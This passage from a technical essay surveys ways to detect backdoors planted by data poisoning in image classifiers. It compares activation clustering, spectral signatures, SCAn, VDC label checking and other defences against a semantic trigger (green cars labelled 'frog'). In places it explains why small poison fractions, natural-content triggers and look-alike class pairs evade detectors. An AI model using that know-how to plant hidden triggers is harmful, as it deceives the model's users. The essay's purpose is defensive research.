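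*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and assumes that the defender has only a few clean images and the model's outputs. It starts with a random trigger and changes it slightly at each step. It keeps every change that makes the trigger more effective. It also keeps some that make it less effective, but does so more rarely as the search goes on. It can search for patches, overlays, filters and warps, including triggers that work on one victim class. But the defender has to specify the type of trigger as a template, a function $F$ that applies to any image. For a green car, the template would have to be something like "repaint the object", which requires an image editor and a guess about what to edit.

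### Why SODA's results differ so much

SODA made no mistakes in the study by its developers, Sun and colleagues, which corresponds to a Youden's J of 1.00, but it scored only 0.07 on the standard CIFAR-10 models of Berta and colleagues. Converted to J, the other results from Sun and colleagues are 0.07 for K-Arm and 0.50 for Ex-Ray, using the 0.8 threshold from Berta and colleagues for Ex-Ray. K-Arm therefore does poorly in both studies, while SODA and Ex-Ray do well only on the relabelled images.

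An obvious difference between the two studies is the backdoor. Sun and colleagues relabelled rare members of an existing class. To label green cars as frogs, a network has to override its evidence for "car", which may force the frog class to use car-related neurons in an unusual way. Labelling fruit as horses creates no such conflict, because fruit doesn't belong to any other class. The network can attach some new features to "horse" and change nothing else. This is a conjecture, since neither team compared the output weights in the two cases.

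It can't be the whole explanation, because SODA's score rose from 0.07 to 0.64 when the same kind of backdoor was in models with the stronger adversarial training, so how a model was trained evidently matters a great deal. Both studies used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, but the standard models of Berta and colleagues reached 94% accuracy, while those of Sun and colleagues reached 85–88%. SODA's settings may fit the less accurate models better, although Berta and colleagues did report the result from the best of the settings recommended for this design.

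The scoring doesn't explain the gap, because Berta and colleagues asked only whether SODA reported any backdoor, which is easier than naming both classes. A low J can come from missed backdoors or from false alarms, and the published scores don't show which. False alarms would be worse for SODA, because they would cast doubt on its clean record in the original study regardless of the type of backdoor.

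SODA did poorly when Berta and colleagues planted a backdoor in all ten classes at once, scoring 0.14 on standard models and 0.21 on adversarially trained ones. The reference method, which compares a model with clean ones, scored 1.00 on both when using ordinary test images. SODA looks for one unusual class among normal ones, whereas comparison with clean models gets easier as the attacker changes more classes.

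The reference method might do much worse on green cars. In its tests, the poisoned classes received many foreign images, and the network often began assigning other foreign images to those classes too, including kinds the attacker had never used. Relabelling thirty green cars should change the network far less. If two clean models differ by a distance of 1 on 5% of 10,000 test images and by 0 on the rest, the standard deviation of the distances is 0.218. A green-car backdoor that added seven more images with a distance of 1 would raise it to 0.219, a change too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between clean models. Inverted images might still reveal the backdoor if the generator produced something like a green car for the class "frog", but Berta and colleagues tested only foreign images, not relabelled members of an existing class.

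## Finding the poisoned images in the training set

A developer who trains the classifier in-house can search the training set for the thirty images of green cars labelled "frog", remove them and train a new network that never learns to classify green cars as frogs. But the thirty images are hard to find among 5,000 images of real frogs with the same label.

The classic methods train a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then examine how that network represents each training image.

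### Splitting each label into two groups

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* starts from the idea that a network labels a frog and a poisoned image "frog" for different reasons. It recognises the frog by features of frogs, and the poisoned image by features of its true class together with the trigger. The method looks for this difference in five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
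2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the images of one label and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Divide these images into two groups with k-means, which puts each image into the group whose average is closest.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned, then move on to the next label.

K-means returns two groups even for a clean label, so the method relies heavily on step 5, for which the paper offers three tests. One compares the groups' sizes. Clean labels split no more unevenly than 70/30, whereas a label with 15% poisoned images usually split 85/15. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer images lie to their own group than to the other. Clean labels scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.

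In the most reliable test, the defender retrains the network without one of the groups, then uses the new network to classify that group. Let $l$ be the number of images that get the label they have in the dataset, and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The defender treats the group as poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

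The clustering made no mistakes on traffic signs where the trigger was a pasted sticky note. It put 99.97% of images in the right group when the trigger was a small pattern in the corner of handwritten digits and 10% of the images under each label were poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels of those digits put only 58.6% in the right group.

In these tests, the poisoned images under a label usually came from a single class, such as stop signs relabelled as speed limits, so the method can work when a backdoor has only one victim class. Having one victim class may even help, since the researchers suggest that poisoned images keep activations similar to those of their true class, which the network has learned to tell apart from the target class. If so, cars labelled as frogs should be easy to distinguish from real frogs.

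### Thirty images among five thousand

The number of green cars is a bigger problem. K-means splits the images into two groups to minimise the total squared distance between each image and its group's average. Isolating the cars can lower that total, but so can splitting the frogs, for example into frogs on leaves and frogs on pale backgrounds.

Suppose the activations of $N$ frogs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and $n$ green cars lie around a point at distance $D$ from the frogs' average. Isolating the cars is then the better split only if, approximately,

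$$\frac{nN}{n+N}\,D^2 \;>\; \frac{2}{\pi}\,(n+N)\,\sigma^2$$

With 500 poisoned images and 4,500 frogs, $D$ has to exceed 2.7 standard deviations. With 30 cars and 5,000 frogs, it has to exceed 10.4. Real activations don't follow such a tidy curve, but a small group still has to be very far away before k-means will isolate it.

This problem didn't arise in the experiments with Activation Clustering, because about 10% or more of the images with the target label were poisoned, whereas the green cars make up only 0.6% of the images labelled "frog". In the traffic sign experiments, poisoning 10% or less didn't produce a working backdoor.

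### Looking along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of forming groups. Let $R(x_i)$ be the activations of image $x_i$ at a late layer and $\hat R$ the average over all images with the same label. The defender subtracts $\hat R$ from every image's activations, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix, and computes its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction along which the images vary most. The outlier score of an image is

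$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender estimates how many images could be poisoned, removes 1.5 times that number from every label, starting with the highest-scoring images, and retrains the classifier.

In an invented example, ten images are labelled "frog" and each has two features. Eight are real frogs. Their first feature, say the brightness of the background, has the values −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their second feature is always 0. The other two images are poisoned, and both have the values (0, 5). The average over all ten images is (0, 1). Subtracting it leaves values whose squares add up to 12 for the first feature and 8 × 1² + 2 × 4² = 40 for the second. The two features are uncorrelated and the second varies more, so $v$ points along the second. Every real frog scores 1 and both poisoned images score 16. A defender who expects two poisoned images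 removes three images, the two poisoned ones and one real frog.

If the poisoned images are closer to the frogs, at (0, 2) instead of (0, 5), the squares of the second feature add up to only 6.4, so $v$ points along the background feature. The poisoned images then score 0, the lowest possible value, and the defender removes three frogs.

The number of poisoned images matters here too. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the label is poisoned and the two groups' averages differ by the vector $\Delta$, the covariance of the whole label is

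$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term is the extra variance that the poisoned images create. If they lie five standard deviations away, this term is 2.25σ² when 10% of the label's images are poisoned, but only 0.15σ² when 0.6% are. If the frogs vary a little more in some other direction, such as pose or background, $v$ will point in that direction instead.

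Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. A distance of 7.7 standard deviations is therefore enough when ε is 10%, and about 32 when ε is 0.6%. They did not try to optimize the constants, so the method can work at shorter distances too.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images under one label, using a single coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In most runs it removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst of the main results, 57 of the 250 poisoned images stayed in the dataset, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%. The method also worked on a more varied target class. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and hid triggered cars in it, the method found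 all of the cars.

Single-pixel triggers may be close to the limit of what feature-space detection can find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean images don't separate well.

### Why natural content may blur the groups

Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned images form their own group in feature space. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still relies on this assumption, computing a version of the spectral score on the grounds that triggers give poisoned images a shared, consistent feature. Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many mislabelled, patch-style poisons.

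Natural content weakens the assumption because the backdoor can reuse activations that the network already produces for green leaves and green frogs. The activations of the poisoned cars may then end up close to those of the frogs. Natural content may defeat FeatureRE's mask for the same reason.

A relabelled car still has wheels and windows, which no frog has, so it may differ from the frogs in many ways besides the trigger. But the late layers keep mainly what the network needs to choose a label, and training pushes their representation of green cars towards the frog class. We can't tell in advance which effect is stronger.

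*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that Activation Clustering fails on backdoors that nobody planted. The silhouette scores of sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. But those networks had never been trained on the trigger patterns with a false label, so they were less likely to represent the patterns separately.

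### Worn objects

Wenger and colleagues ran both methods on the training sets of their face recognisers. Activation Clustering flagged 58–74% of the clean images and missed 35–76% of the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures found 41–45% of the poisoned images, depending on the object. Retraining without the flagged images lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

The researchers attribute the missed detections to the natural objects used as triggers, but the amount of poison is an equally plausible cause. They trained on 80% of their clean photographs, about 43 per person. They also included about 143 poisoned photographs, a quarter of the training set, all labeled with the target's name. So about 77% of the images under that name were poisoned. The size and silhouette tests in Activation Clustering treat the smaller group as suspicious, and the proof for Spectral Signatures requires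 the poisoned images to be a minority, so both defenses might also have missed a pasted white square at this rate.

The small effect of retraining is also unsurprising. If the defender removes 40% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, about 17% of the remaining training set is still poisoned. Wenger and colleagues found elsewhere in the study that poisoning 15–25% of the data is enough for a highly effective attack.

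As further evidence, they compared activations directly. The correlation between clean and triggered photographs was 0.60–0.86 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33–0.74 in the last fully connected layer. They conclude that both kinds of image activate largely the same neurons. But a high correlation doesn't rule out separate groups. If 95% of the neurons behave identically and the other 5% differ consistently, the correlation is high and a detector can still tell the images apart.

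The correlations don't predict which objects the methods detect, either. Sunglasses had the lowest correlation in both layers, so they should have been the easiest to find. But Spectral Signatures found 41% of the poisoned images with sunglasses, compared with 44% of those with the filled-in tattoo, which had the highest correlation in the fully connected layer.

### A stop sign at an angle

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, rotated images by a fixed angle and gave them a false label, so their trigger adds nothing to the picture. A rotation, like a warp, isn't strictly a semantic trigger, but a tilted stop sign is still natural content. They poisoned far less data than Wenger and colleagues did, 0.3% of the traffic-sign images and 0.1% of the face images. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

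| Images and angle | Spectral Signatures: poisoned images found | Clean images removed | Activation Clustering: poisoned images found | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 45° | 77% | 18% | 80% | 40% |
| Traffic signs, 90° | 75% | 18% | 59% | 38% |
| Faces, 45° | 4% | 15% | 76% | 14% |
| Faces, 90° | 40% | 15% | 40% | 14% |

Some of these averages come from runs with all-or-nothing results. In one traffic-sign setting, Activation Clustering found more than 98% of the poisoned images in four runs and none in a fifth. On faces rotated by 90°, Spectral Signatures found none of the poisoned images in three of five runs. Within each setting, the runs differed only in their random seeds, so latent separability isn't a fixed property of the trigger or the dataset.

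A defender could train several networks and remove every image that any of them flags. If each run had an independent 40% chance of working, five runs would give a 92% chance that at least one worked. But if each run also removed an independent random 15% of the clean images, the defender would lose about 56% of them.

Removing only some of the poisoned images isn't enough. Spectral Signatures detected about three quarters of the poisoned traffic signs, but the attack still worked about 42% of the time after retraining. Wu and colleagues also planted a backdoor that worked only on stop signs, and relabelling four of about 39,000 images gave it a 69% success rate.

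### Later detectors

Later methods try to make the difference between poisoned and clean images easier to see:

- SCAn, from *Demon in the Variant*, treats each image's activations as a class average plus a variation that has the same distribution in every class. It then tests whether two averages fit a label better than one.
- Confusion training adds clean images with random labels to the training. These disrupt the ordinary features, so the poisoned images are the ones whose labels the network can still learn.
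- Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between activations instead of unusual values.
- ASSET trains a network with opposing goals on a small clean set and on the suspect set, to drive the poisoned images' losses away from the rest.

SCAn should handle green cars better than Spectral Signatures because it can discount the directions in which every class varies. Confusion training depends on the trigger being independent of ordinary features. A white square is independent of them, but the green-car backdoor is built from the features for "car" and "green", which random labels on clean cars and frogs would also disrupt.

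*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared its own method, which checks labels, with SCAn, confusion training and Spectral Signatures. None of the six triggers tested was semantic. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method found for two of the triggers, and the average share of clean images it wrongly flagged across all six. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, warp | Clean images flagged | ImageNet-100, patch | ImageNet-100, warp | Clean images flagged |
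|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 62% | 57% | 49% | 48% | 45% | 50% |
| SCAn | 96% | 91% | 2.8% | 97% | 59% | 1.8% |
| Confusion training | 97% | 95% | 0.5% | 94% | 0% | 0.4% |
| VDC | 99.9% | 99.96% | 2.75% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.55% |

The comparison is again unfair to Spectral Signatures because so many of the images under the target label were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that label had 4,500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. On ImageNet-100, it had 4,950 poisoned images and 500 clean ones, so 91% were poisoned.

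SCAn and confusion training are clearly better than the older methods in this setting, but confusion training found 95% of warped images on one dataset and none on the other. Good results on patches therefore don't reliably predict how well these methods would find thirty images of green cars.

### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that no improvement to such detectors can solve the problem in general, because without assumptions about natural images or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from features already in the data. A tennis ball in a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". By most definitions these features would count as backdoors, even though they come from unpoisoned data.

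The paper concludes that every defence must assume something and can fail when that assumption is false. Defences that assume latent separability fail when an attacker makes poisoned and clean images overlap in the network's latent space. Those that assume a small trigger fail when the trigger is as large as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, which is false when the poisoned images have correct labels. Green cars labelled "frog" fit this assumption quite well, since training on them doesn't help the network recognise cars or frogs.

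The researchers propose their own assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as a test that each image passes or fails, much like the predicate that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use for semantic backdoors, so it doesn't have to be a pattern that someone added. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of the trained model on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other such images are in the training set. The strength of the feature is

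$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

which is how much one more example changes the model's behaviour. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

This approach could be hard to apply to green cars. A random half of the dataset usually contains between 10 and 20 of the 30 relabelled cars. If the network can learn the rule from five cars, adding one more changes little, so the feature looks weak. Smaller subsets would help, but the defender doesn't know what size to choose.

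A developer has a reason to target the planted trigger even if some other feature is stronger, because the green cars have the wrong label. This counters the researchers' argument for their assumption, which is that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for a defence to target the planted one instead.

That is also the general argument's weak point when it is applied to this attack. In the paper's main example, the researchers pasted hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". Every image is plausible and correctly labelled, so there is no reason to reject any of them. The argument also assumes no knowledge of what natural images look like, and anyone who can recognise a frog has some.

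### Checking the labels

A person can see that a green car labelled "frog" is mislabelled without knowing that green paint is the trigger, or even that there is a backdoor. Checking labels by eye avoids nearly every difficulty in the earlier sections, because the trigger's size, its changing pixels and its restriction to cars no longer matter.

Activation Clustering already made some use of this. The paper suggested showing the user a mosaic of the images in each group, and in its example the user sees a group of stop signs labeled as speed limit signs. But the user only sees such a group if the clustering has isolated it.

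VDC checks every image by machine. For each label, a language model writes questions with known answers. For "airplane", one might be whether the object was designed to fly. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and returns text, answers the questions for each image with that label. It also answers general questions, such as a request to describe the picture, and the language model judges whether the answers match the label. The image's score is the share of correct answers:

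$$s_i = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{j=1}^{N_q}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer } j \text{ is correct}\big]$$

where $N_q$ is the number of questions. The defender removes images that score below a threshold. VDC doesn't train on the suspect data, so the backdoor never enters the detector.

It found more than 99.8% of poisoned images for all six triggers on both datasets. It wrongly flagged the same share of clean images for every trigger, as expected from a method that ignores triggers.

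Zhu and colleagues distinguish "poisoned samples", whose pixels the attacker has changed, from "noisy labels", where only the label is wrong. They didn't test semantic triggers under that name, but by their definitions a relabelled green car is a noisy label. They also report that detectors designed for poisoned samples do badly on noisy labels. Random labelling errors, unlike the relabelled cars, have no common trigger, so this doesn't prove that those detectors would miss the cars, but it's another reason not to rely on them.

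If VDC works as well on the running example as it did on CIFAR-10, it will flag all thirty cars and about 1,370 correctly labelled images, so only 2% of its alarms would be right. False alarms matter less here than they did for STRIP, which has to accept or reject each image as it arrives. The developer can delete all 1,400 images and lose less than 3% of the dataset, or have someone check them, which takes about two hours at five seconds each.

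A developer without a vision-language model could train a classifier on half the data and use it to check the labels of the other half. That is riskier, because each half would contain about fifteen of the relabelled cars. The experiment with four stop signs suggests that fifteen could be enough to teach the classifier the false rule, and the classifier would then confirm the false labels.

### Labels that are hard to check

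Label checking works less well when the victim and target classes look alike. In Sun and colleagues' backdoors, a brain labelled "Garfield" is easy to spot, but a striped T-shirt labelled "pullover" or a plaid shirt labelled "coat" could pass for an honest mistake, especially in a tiny picture. An attacker who expects label checks can choose such a pair, but mistaking a shirt for a coat is usually less harmful than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

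Some photographs also contain more than one object. A picture of a duck on a lake may have a boat in the background, and then the label "boat" isn't clearly wrong.

Checking the labels in a face recognition dataset requires knowing what the people look like. A vision-language model can detect that a photograph shows a woman in sunglasses, but not which of ten volunteers she is. Somebody who knows the volunteers could check the names, or the developer could compare each photograph with a trusted picture of the person named in its label.

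Label checking cannot find the poisoned images of cats in hats, because their labels are correct. It also fails against any other attack that adds a feature to correctly labelled images. The argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* is strongest for these attacks.

### Training that avoids the false rule

Another option is to leave the poisoned images in the dataset and try to stop the network from learning the false association. Causality-inspired training treats the trigger as a confounder, something that links images and labels without being a reason for the label. For example, green paint on a car predicts "frog" only because an attacker relabelled green cars as frogs.

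One version trains two networks. The first trains only briefly, so it mainly learns the false rule. The second trains on the same data, but its training penalizes relying on the same features as the first and gives more weight to the images the first network misclassifies.

This method requires the first network to learn the backdoor before the real task. That is plausible for a patch, because one simple pattern predicts the labels of hundreds or thousands of images. The green-car rule is an exception covering thirty images, while nearly 5,000 other cars have the correct label. A network will probably learn to recognise cars first and the exception later. The first network would then capture mostly legitimate features, and the penalty would steer the second one away from them. I therefore expect the method to do worse on green cars than on patches, though a direct test could prove this wrong.

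### A model without its data

The methods in this section require the training set. A customer who buys a finished classifier can't check any labels and has to use methods that inspect the model, such as SODA.

A customer who gets the training data from the seller and checks every label still has to trust whoever trained the model, or train it again. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Even proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm isn't enough, because the trainer can plant the backdoor by manipulating the algorithm's random numbers. The triggers in that paper are slight perturbations that require a secret key, not natural content.
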